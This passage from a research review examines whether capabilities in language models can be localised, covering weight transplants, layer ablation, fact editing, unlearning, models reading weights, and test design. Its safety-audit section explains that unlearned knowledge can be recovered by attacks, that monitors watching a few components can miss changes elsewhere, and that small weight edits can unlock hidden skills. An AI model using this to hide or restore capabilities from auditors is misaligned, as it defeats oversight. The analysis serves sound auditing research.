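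where $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the change in those directions and $d$ is the width of the stream. Random changes give a value of 1. Changes to the query and key matrices averaged 2.08. For o_proj and the MLP's down matrix, which write to the stream, they used the 50 directions with the strongest effect on the model's predictions, and the average was only 1.10.

The query and key matrices had the same pattern in the last stretch of ordinary pretraining, so alignment training is not needed to produce it. Ruscio and Thompson also trained three copies of one small model from the same checkpoint. The enrichment was 6.9 with plain text, 3.5 with supervised fine-tuning and 3.7 with DPO.

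They explain this by noting that the gradient for a matrix is a sum over tokens, $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^{\top}$, where $a_t$ is the matrix's input and $\delta_t$ is the error signal at its output. For the query and key matrices, $a_t$ comes from the residual stream, which varies mostly along a few directions whatever the model is being trained to do, so the updates follow the same pattern. They also found that training any single group of matrices still works, and conclude that the pattern describes where training puts its updates, not which matrices can carry them.

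### Layers that stay critical

Nepal and colleagues found the same layers critical for mathematics before and after every kind of post-training they tested, so this kind of location does survive a change of recipe. They zeroed one layer at a time in versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. Outside the earliest layers, zeroing layer 23 caused the largest drop in every Qwen version, and zeroing layers 15 and 18 caused the largest drops in the Llama versions. Accuracy fell by 60% to 80% at these critical layers, while zeroing any one layer lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 10% to 30%.

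This is compatible with the studies in which the location depended on the recipe, because those studies measured something else. Weight differences and emergent heads show what training changed, while removing a layer shows what the finished model relies on, including everything it learned in pretraining. A layer that does arithmetic would stay critical under every recipe, even if none of them changed it much.

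Nepal and colleagues' examples suggest that this may be what happens. Asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, Qwen without layer 23 correctly calculated a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and set up the division, but gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 also followed a sensible plan but got the divisions wrong. These are only two answers, but they agree with Shrestha and colleagues' later finding that removing such layers can damage simple sums. The stable location may therefore matter for arithmetic, which every version needs for these benchmarks, rather than for whatever reasoning training adds.

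The evidence also covers only two model families, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the critical layers differ between them. The most relevant result for o_proj comes from disabling attention and the MLP separately in the instruction-tuned models. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both parts contributed. In Llama's layer 18, disabling attention had little effect, while disabling the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer. Everything attention adds goes through o_proj, so Llama could do without o_proj in one of the two layers that its mathematics depends on most.

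## Does a correct location explain the model or show where to change it?

Nepal and colleagues found that layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B is critical for mathematics. Even if the model does division in this layer, we still don't know what algorithm it uses, and we can't predict whether it will get 121/0.7 right. We also don't know whether to change layer 23 or something else to make the model divide better or stop dividing.

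Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, show how much an algorithm adds to a location. Anyone who knows how they work can predict that a model that has just read "blick dax" will tend to continue a later "blick" with "dax", although neither is a word. The prediction would be the same if the head sat in a different layer. (Prediction doesn't strictly need an algorithm. Scores on a thousand division problems would also give a fair idea of how the model will do on similar ones.)

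Knowing that o_proj multiplies a vector by a matrix in every block doesn't explain reasoning, because the meaning of the result depends on the attention heads' output and on what later blocks do with the result. An explanation would have to follow the computation through several modules, so a claim that reasoning resides in one of them is at best a hint about where to start.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

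*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model showed where to change it, and found that it did not.

They used causal tracing, the restoration test that Choe and colleagues later ran on 17 models. They added noise to the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which made the answer "Spain" less likely, and then restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. A layer's tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when the outputs of the five layers around it are restored.

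They then tried to make the model answer "Sweden". Their main editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to the MLP's down matrix in one chosen layer, $\ell$. The rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$R_\ell = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{Sweden}) - P(\text{Sweden})}{1 - P(\text{Sweden})}$$

Hase and colleagues did this for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, editing each fact at nine different layers. If a location shows where to edit, layers with a large tracing effect for a fact should also be good places to rewrite it. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. They also asked how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains:

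| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the variation that the choice of layer explains must come from the last layer's poor results. But the finding also held for other measures of success, for a second model and dataset, and for three other editing methods. Hase and colleagues also tried four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the goals and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editing task copied the tracing test, including its noise. Even then, always editing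 an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to the score for "Spain". An edit at layer 6 that adds 8 to the score for "Sweden" changes the answer, even though layers 16 to 20 still add a total of 5 to the score for "Spain". In a real model, the later layers would also react to the edit. Hase and colleagues summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and leave it to others to test.

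Later work supports the idea that the old fact survives. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) looks for a single sparse mask that disables selected parts of an edited model and undoes edits in general. The mask reversed over 70% of edits that were not used to find it. It mainly removed excessive attention, and the MLP pathways still encoded the original facts. The paper concludes that methods like ROME suppress the retrieval of a fact and don't change what the model has stored. It also calls this mechanism necessary for an edit to work, because applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%, but that means more than a third of edits still succeeded without it.

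The choice of where to edit a model still affects how well the edit works. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, limited to a well-chosen part of the model, beats the leading specialised methods and scales to 100,000 edits and models with 72 billion parameters. The researchers chose the part by testing many positions and measuring how well the edits worked. In Hase and colleagues' regression, the layer also mattered a great deal, but tracing did not help in choosing it.

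### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour was?

If ROME can rewrite a fact in almost any layer, a successful edit can't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Yet researchers often edit a candidate location and take the change in behaviour as confirmation that the location was correct.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes the same point about a broader behaviour, truthfulness. Wang and Veitch first repeated a well-known experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell truthful from untruthful answers, and kept the 16 heads whose classifiers worked best. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, and the difference was significant ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

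Even with this matched control, the method might simply have produced poor vectors for the random heads, because the classifier and the added vector came from the same activations. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The edits at the 16 selected heads did about as well as their benchmark for aligning the full model, which trained every layer's output projection with rank-1 adapters. The edits at the random heads often did just as well.

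They then edited one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, 5 matched the benchmark, and the classifier had ranked none of these 5 highly. If the sample is representative, around 200 of the 1,024 heads would work as well, though with only 24 draws the number could plausibly be from about 70 to 430. Each edit changes the model through one head's slice of one output projection, so someone who tried only one of the five heads could easily have claimed that truthfulness is located there.

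Each edit writes through a single head's slice, but it is not fully local because its strength at any moment depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may be special in some weaker sense. The result covers only one behaviour in one fairly old model. Still, Wang and Veitch needed only one clear counterexample, because in the usual argument a successful edit counts as evidence whatever the behaviour.

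They distinguish a weak and a strong meaning of localisation. In the weak sense, a behaviour is localised in a place if editing that place can change the behaviour, so any successful edit trivially shows localisation. In the strong sense, the place is unique or at least necessary. There may be useful meanings in between, but they see none that would apply to a location that is no better than a random one.

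### Unlearning

Erasing knowledge is a harder test of a location than changing an answer, because the knowledge should stay gone. Many unlearning methods try to find the parameters that store some information and then change only those. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) and work by Hase and colleagues for the finding that targeting the located parameters is not what makes unlearning or editing succeed.

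There are two possible reasons for this. Location might not matter, or the methods might be finding the wrong parameters. To separate these, Boglioni and colleagues built models in which they knew the right answer:

1. They took OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as phone numbers and driver's licences.
2. They split the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network.
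3. They continued pretraining. Text about a group's people could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them.
4. They asked current unlearning methods to remove three of the groups and keep the other three.

The erasure methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks designed to restore the information often worked. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the correct weights, even a simple gradient-based method erased the information thoroughly and resisted those attacks.

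This seems to conflict with Hase and colleagues, who found that tracing didn't help with erasing facts. But they judged erasure by the model's output probabilities, which edits almost anywhere in the network can lower. Location matters more when someone will try to recover the information. LACUNA also had a small set of correct weights to find because the researchers had put the information there. A model trained normally may spread a fact more widely, and Hochman and colleagues found a second path for over 80% of the facts they tested.

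### Asking a language model to read the weights

These methods are all used to locate a capability within a model. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported something closer to an explanation in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the parameters of another neural network and asked it what the network did. They also had it repair networks and write new ones by choosing the weights directly, without gradient descent. They call this weight-space programming.

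In the main reading task, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a small network as text, with no tools, and had to name the game the network had learned to play. It got all four games right and was 99% confident about Breakout. It also named the shapes three image generators produced.

Several people soon pointed out that the set-up gives models a lot of help. The prompt labels the network's inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each input belongs to one cell of a grid. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to add up the size of the first-layer weights for each cell. In the heatmap for Breakout, the player appears as a horizontal line at the bottom. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, found that an open model small enough for a laptop could also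 name three of the games, taking about an hour for each. So models can do this task, but it mostly requires reading the spatial layout of the first-layer weights.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the experiments by the strength of their evidence. In one of the best results on reading weights, Astra had to find the heads that copy earlier text in three small language models whose input and output layers Takehi and colleagues had removed. This was a question about what a part does, and the researchers could check the answer against measurements. Astra's list matched the measured heads exactly in all three models. But it failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic. After the researchers let it see attention patterns on texts of its choice, it was right three times out of three, which would happen by chance one time in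 eight.

One of Astra's game-playing networks scored 517 points at Breakout, compared with 25 for a network that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. But Maier notes that Astra first designed a strategy, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and then translated it into weights. Writing an algorithm as weights doesn't require the ability to find one in trained weights.

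### Frogs and trees

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether such answers come from following the computation or from recognising a familiar kind of network. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude Opus 5.5 all their weights as text, without tools or labels. CIFAR-10, the most familiar of the datasets, has small photos in four vehicle classes and six animal classes.

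| What the network had learned | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10, with the wrong classes | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights then shuffled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Photos of fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images of land | animal photos, as in CIFAR-10 | 70% |

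The second row is the most informative. Reordering the outputs preserves the network's function except for which number each output has. Claude still saw that four outputs belonged together, so it was reading the numerical data. But it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. The satellite network, which was 99.57% accurate, had a feature that responded to green and fired most on trees. Claude correctly linked this feature to one of the outputs but called that output "frog".

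Claude was much better at local arithmetic. For instance, it inferred that one network had trained for only about three steps because its batch normalisation variance estimates were near 0.729. This running estimate starts at 1, and by default each step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the newly measured variance. If the measured variance is close to zero, the estimate after three steps is about $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

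Ahmed concludes that this model's weight reading is better described as local arithmetic plus knowledge of common datasets than as tracing the computation. That fits the results, but most conditions had only one run, and following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader. Ahmed didn't test Astra and says the audit doesn't refute Takehi and colleagues. Stronger models may also do better. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Downes, 2026) quotes Lex Toumbourou as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 "performed much better than Opus 5.5" in informal tests. Ahmed also cites *Weight Oracles*, in which language models trained for the task simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy with the help of code.

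### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 weight-space programming tasks. Agents can analyse the weights with numerical tools, but they can run the network only a limited number of times, and not at all in the ten reading tasks. Those ten include naming the environment a small network trained in, finding induction heads, and working out from a weight difference what concept fine-tuning taught. To stop agents from relying on remembered positions, the benchmark rotates and reorders the weights without changing each network's function.

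The table gives average scores (maximum 1) for the reading, repair and feasibility tasks. The repair tasks require an edit that fixes a fault without harming other abilities. In the feasibility tasks, some edits can work because the model has the skill but something is blocking it, while others can't because the model never learned the skill.

| Agent | Reading | Repair | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
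| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 | 0.571 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 0.404 | 0.492 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 | 0.300 | 0.491 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 | 0.187 | 0.181 |

The best reading score is high, and memorised positions can't explain it. The score doesn't contradict Ahmed's result, because these agents could calculate and many of the networks were small. An agent might still recognise a familiar environment by its general structure. GPT-6.1-sol's repair score leaves out four of the thirteen tasks. All the scores are lower bounds, because every run the automatic audit flagged counts as zero until someone reviews it.

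High reading scores didn't carry over to the other tasks. On feasibility, the Claude models scored at about chance, and GPT-6.1-sol scored lower. An agent can therefore be good at recognising what a network is for and still be unable to tell whether a skill is blocked or missing.

### One fault, several places to fix it

Takehi and colleagues' best-known result is an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model. Astra could inspect the weights with code and run the model on practice problems up to 50 times. It found a direction associated with repetition and subtracted it from 0.016% of the weights, which raised the score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, which accounted for most of the improvement. The unedited model could already solve many of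 the problems but kept repeating itself until it reached the limit. As a check, Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on a small Gemma model that rarely loops, and its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) later had Astra edit the same Qwen model in three independent searches. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* lists the layers involved in the original edit.

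| Search | Place | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | down_proj, layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 40.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, main run | down_proj, layer 23 | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Second run | down_proj, layer 23 | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Third run | down_proj, layer 23 | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

Several changes can probably stop the same kind of loop, and the mathematics is probably elsewhere. Editing layers 15 and 19 worked, and so did a separate edit to about a thousand numbers in layer 23. If a successful edit showed where a capability resides, mathematics would reside in all of these places. Because the edits are in down_proj, they would also be evidence against o_proj.

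It's also unclear how much understanding the weights contributed to these edits, because Astra could try candidates and keep the best. In the larger Qwen3.5-9B, one edit raised the score on the practice problems by 29.69 points but lowered it on the real test by 0.35. Astra didn't choose that edit, and in 6 of the 16 searches it kept the original weights.

### Control without an explanation

An edit can be useful without an explanation. The Qwen model answers far more questions after its edit, and Weight Patching's scores help determine which parts of several models to merge. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities depend on particular attention heads, and that disabling these heads selectively removes those capabilities.

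Weight arithmetic does without a location altogether. To steer a trait such as sycophancy, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show the trait and another to show its opposite. They subtract one set of weights from the other and add a multiple of the result to the model they want to change:

$$w = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\, w$$

A negative $\alpha$ reduces the trait. In some tests on sycophancy, this carried over to unfamiliar situations better than adding vectors to activations did. Developers can also use the same difference to detect when an unrelated fine-tuning run moves the weights in a direction similar to one for "evil" behaviour, which gives them a warning before anyone has seen the model misbehave.

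The method gives some control over a trait without anyone having to know what any matrix computes, but we learn very little from it about how the model produces that trait. The evidence that it works comes from fairly simple tests. The fine-tuning examples also determine what the direction captures, so a direction built from crude examples of bad behaviour might miss a subtler kind.

### What this means for a safety audit

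Suppose an auditor has located a dangerous capability, such as skill at writing malware, in a few modules. The location alone isn't enough for the auditor to report that the developer understands the capability, can remove it, or can monitor it.

Understanding the model would mean knowing at least which requests it can carry out and how well. The auditor would have to learn that by testing the model's behaviour, just as if nobody had located the capability.

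After an attempt to remove a capability, a model may stop showing it but still have it. The unlearning methods in LACUNA passed tests of the model's answers, but attacks then recovered the information. Disabling the located modules could have the same result, especially if other modules can perform the same function or if someone can fine-tune the model afterwards.

Monitoring a few modules works only if the behaviour can't arise without them. Wang and Veitch point out that changes at unrelated heads can alter truthfulness, so a monitor that covers only the selected heads could miss those changes.

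Audits can also go wrong when they find no sign of a capability. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.9% on MATH-500, and an auditor could reasonably have reported that it was bad at mathematics. In Hu and colleagues' tests, changing 1,023 weights more than quadrupled its score on the same problems. If the skill had been dangerous, anyone with the model's files could have unlocked it. The feasibility scores in WeightBench suggest that the agents tested there can't yet reliably detect such cases from the weights.

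Developers might do better to decide in advance where a capability goes than to search for it later. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) points to training methods, such as gradient routing, that steer a chosen capability into a region set aside for it. LACUNA's models rely on the same idea, which worked well for phone numbers and driver's licences. A broad skill like reasoning probably shares much more of the network with everything else the model does, so it may be much harder to confine.

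## How should a localisation claim be tested?

In most models, nobody chose where a capability would go, so researchers have to test for its location. The o_proj claim is a good example because the models are public and most of the missing experiments are simple.

### What to claim, and about which models

"Reasoning resides in o_proj" is too vague to fail a test. Shao and Wu have evidence for the weaker of the six claims listed earlier, but their hypothesis goes further. Here is a version of it that could turn out false:

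> In dense transformers with 1 to 32 billion parameters that learned competition mathematics through fine-tuning, restoring the base model's o_proj weights removes more of the improvement than restoring other sets of weights of the same size.

This claim names a capability, an intervention, a comparison and a population. Researchers often leave out the population. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and points out that researchers haven't agreed on what a representative sample of language models would be. The claim above excludes hybrids and mixture-of-experts models, which makes it less impressive but much easier to test. Someone who only wants to describe one model doesn't need a sample, but can't generalise the findings to other models.

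### Predictions before new models

Let $s(A)$ be the base model's score, $s(B)$ the fine-tuned model's score, and $B^{S \leftarrow A}$ the fine-tuned model with the set of weights $S$ restored to its base values. The share of the improvement that disappears is

$$L(S) = \frac{s(B) - s(B^{S \leftarrow A})}{s(B) - s(A)}$$

If the base model scores 50%, the fine-tuned model 80%, and the fine-tuned model with the old o_proj 56%, then $L = 0.8$. Before testing a new model pair, a researcher could write down these predictions:

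- Restoring o_proj gives an $L$ of at least 0.5.
- Every control set of the same size gives an $L$ less than half as large.
- Scores on trivia questions and ordinary conversation fall by less than 5 points.

These thresholds are judgement calls, but fixing them in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. For the o_proj transplant that stopped helping at 7B parameters, anyone writing a prediction beforehand would have had to specify whether to move the normalisation weights along with o_proj, and what a failure would mean.

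The researcher should also keep constant the prompt, the program that reads the answers, the token limit and the sampling temperature (how randomly the model chooses tokens). *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that temperature alone could change a model's score by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed AIME scores by up to 8 points, so all the hybrids should run on the same hardware and software.

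Testing seven modules also makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares seven prompting methods with a baseline, corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni procedure. To count as significant, the smallest of the seven p-values has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next smallest below 0.05/6, and so on.

### Matched controls

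In Qwen2.5-32B, the query matrix is the obvious control for o_proj because it is the same size. The MLP matrices are larger, so an MLP control should use only some of their neurons. Each neuron has $d$ weights in each of the three MLP matrices, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Since o_proj has $d^2$ weights, $d/3$ neurons match it, which is about 1,707 of the 27,648 neurons in each block. Another control is to pick the same number of weights at random from all the other modules.

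The researcher can compare o_proj with many random slices. If o_proj were no different from 19 random slices, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of them, so beating all 19 is significant at the 5% level. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits (subsets of a model's components and connections that can perform a task) and compared each with 100 random baselines of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100 of its baselines.

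Equal size doesn't mean an equal edit. In the 32B pair, o_proj's weight difference has at least twice the norm of the query matrix's, so restoring o_proj disturbs the model more. To compensate, the researcher can restore o_proj only part of the way:

$$W_O = W_O(B) - \alpha\,\Delta W_O, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|\Delta W_Q\|}{\|\Delta W_O\|}$$

If o_proj still does more damage than the query matrix after this correction, the difference doesn't come from the size of the edit.

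The test also needs a control. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of the models, and then checked that their method detected the difference. A similar check for o_proj would train two copies of a model on the same invented skill, updating only o_proj in the first and only an equally large slice of the MLP in the second. A good test should attribute the skill to o_proj only in the first copy.

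### Equivalent weights

A function-preserving change to the value and output projections may alter a result, depending on the measurement and on whether the change applies to both models in a pair or only one.

| Measurement | Same change to both models | Change to the fine-tuned model only |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of o_proj's weight difference | can change | can change |
| Transplant of o_proj alone | stays the same | can change |
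| Joint transplant of v_proj and o_proj | stays the same | stays the same |
| Setting o_proj to zero | stays the same | stays the same |
| Overwriting o_proj with random numbers | can change | can change |

The researcher can confirm this by making such a change and repeating the measurement. The joint transplant is a safer basis than moving o_proj alone for a claim about what the model computes, because these changes never affect it. For selective training, the researcher can rescale the base model first and tune the learning rate separately for each module.

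### Testing parts together

Modules can depend on each other, so the plan should include combinations of modules. Suppose the researcher divides the model's weights into five groups: query and key, value, output, MLP, and everything else. There are 32 ways to take each group from either the base or the fine-tuned model. These cover transplants in both directions, because a base model with the fine-tuned value and output projections is also a fine-tuned model with the other three groups restored to their base weights.

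With all 32 scores, the researcher can also remove the effect of order that makes cumulative swaps hard to interpret. For each group $i$, average the gain from adding it over all possible orders of the $m$ groups:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[f(\text{groups before } i, \text{ and } i) - f(\text{groups before } i)\big]$$

This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among contributors. If two projections are useless alone but work together, each gets half the credit. But the average does not show that they depend on each other, so the researcher should also publish all 32 scores.

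Each of these models should be tested on more than mathematics. A reasonable minimum is long competition problems, sums with one-token answers, factual questions and a few hundred graded conversations, along with a record of the share of answers that hit the token limit. The extra scores help to distinguish lost reasoning from lost arithmetic or general damage.

The table lists other explanations for results that seem to favour o_proj, with a test for each.

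| Alternative explanation | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|
| A larger matrix has a larger norm | Compare the change per weight |
| Only the overall scale of o_proj matters | Rescale the base model's own o_proj to the new norm |
| The result depends on how the weights are written down | Repeat it after function-preserving changes |
| Almost any edit lets the model solve some new problems | Transplant random slices of equal size, and count losses as well as gains |
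| The hybrid only writes longer or better-formatted answers | Make the base model write as much, and add a worked example to the prompt |
| Two modules work only as a pair | Transplant them together |
| Training anywhere brings out an existing skill | Train only the query matrix or an MLP slice, and separately freeze only o_proj |
| Ablation damages the model in general | Score other abilities, including ones of similar difficulty |
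| Other layers compensate for a disabled part | Disable the suspected backups as well |
| The researcher chose the best of many edits | Test the chosen edit on new problems |
| The result belongs to one base model or recipe | Repeat it across families and recipes |

### How many problems

Shao and Wu's transplant raised the AIME score from 6.7% to 20%. Suppose those are the true rates, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If each model gets its own set of $n$ independent problems, the usual formula is

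$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.222}{0.0178} \approx 98.1$$

So each model needs about 99 problems. With 30, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 34%.

Testing both models on the same problems can reduce the number of problems needed. If the hybrid solves everything the base model solved and more, 52 shared problems are enough. If it loses 40% of the old successes but makes up for them on other problems, 75 are needed. If the models' successes are uncorrelated, using the same problems does not reduce the number.

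Another option is to run the same 30 problems many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows what this can and can't do. With $K$ answers to each problem from each model, the variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's answers to the same problem vary, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the models' true difference varies from problem to problem. Repeated sampling shrinks only the first two terms. In one of Miller's examples, sampling 10 answers per question instead of 1 on 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With Miller's values and 30 questions, the smallest detectable difference would be about 17 points even with unlimited sampling.

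Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for nine models on small benchmarks such as AIME. Independent answers to AIME's 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the top of that range may refer to the full spread between the lowest and highest scores. They recommend at least ten runs.

They also tested both models in Shao and Wu's smallest pair ten times each on AIME 2024. The base model averaged 11.3% (standard deviation 3.6 points) and the distilled model averaged 28.7% (standard deviation 4.8 points).

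These figures are enough to estimate the noise from the choice of problems. For right-or-wrong answers, the total variance per problem is $p(1-p)$, which is $0.113 \times 0.887 = 0.100$ for the base model. Variation between runs accounts for $30 \times 0.036^2 = 0.039$ of this. The remaining 0.061 comes from differences between problems, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.061/30} = 0.045$, or 4.5 points.

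| Source of noise in the AIME score (points) | Base model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, one run | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Random answers, average of ten runs | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Choice of 30 problems, however many runs | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Averaging over ten runs removes most of the noise between runs, but none of the noise from the choice of problems. That choice wouldn't matter if the claim were only about those 30 problems, but a claim about reasoning is about problems in general. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tests models on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025 and reports large differences in accuracy between years, which gives an idea of how much the choice can matter.

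The ten-run average also suggests that Shao and Wu's base model scored low by chance. Measured against that average of 11.3%, the hybrid's lead shrinks from 13.3 points to 8.7. Detecting an 8.7-point difference would take about 270 problems per model if each model were tested on a separate set. The two evaluations used different settings, so this comparison is rough.

Repeated sampling is still worth doing, especially with larger benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually causes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, pairing results by question lowers the smallest statistically significant difference from about 11 points to 8, and adding repeated sampling lowers it to between 2 and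 4.

### A grid of models

A thousand problems would still tell us about only one pair of models. For the wider claim, the researcher needs a sample of models, which could be a grid:

- three base models from different families, such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2
- two training recipes, such as distillation and online reinforcement learning
- two training tasks, such as mathematics and programming
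- three random seeds for each combination

That makes 36 trained models. Comparing seeds shows how much a result varies when nothing of interest has changed, and adding test problems can't replace this. Wang found that on one benchmark, models that differed only in their training seed had significantly different scores more often than the choice of questions would explain. The seeds here vary only the fine-tuning. Varying the starting weights requires repeated pretraining, so the researcher would have to use a suite such as Pythia, as Trott did.

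Someone might try to save money by testing five fine-tuned checkpoints of one base model. But they inherit the same weights, pretraining data and quirks, so they tend to agree whether or not the claim is true of other models. If $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same base model, then $m$ checkpoints carry as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With five checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 cases. Miller describes the same problem with exam questions about a shared passage. On one reading benchmark, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that treated the questions as independent.

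Shao and Wu's six pairs share one recipe, so they count as a single case when testing whether the finding holds across recipes. The hypothesis that o_proj has the largest effect also came from these pairs, so they can't confirm it. If each of the seven modules were equally likely to have the largest effect, o_proj would still come first in one new family 14% of the time, but in all of three new families only 0.3% of the time.

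| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| o_proj beats its controls in every family, recipe and task | A general claim about models like those in the grid |
| It does so in Qwen under both recipes, but not in Llama or OLMo | A claim about Qwen |
| It does so in every family, but only after distillation | A claim about distillation |
| o_proj has a large effect everywhere, and so do its controls | o_proj matters, but the capability isn't specially located there |
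| The top module changes from seed to seed | No claim about a particular module |
| The intervals are too wide to separate o_proj from its controls | None |

A claim that an effect is specific to one model family needs a direct comparison of the effect across families. If the o_proj effect is significant in Qwen but not in Llama, the two effects may still be about the same size. The variance of the difference between two effects is the sum of their variances, so detecting a difference takes twice as many problems per model as detecting a single effect of the same size.

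### Several explanations may pass

Even a well-run test may find more than one part of a network that can perform the task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every subset of its connections, and 85 subsets computed the function perfectly on their own. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

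They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its steps when a researcher intervenes on them. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

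Networks this small may be a poor guide to language models. Training them on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, and a language model learns far more than four. However, the same team found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. A developer who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works, but the claim that reasoning resides in o_proj requires an explanation that is close to unique.

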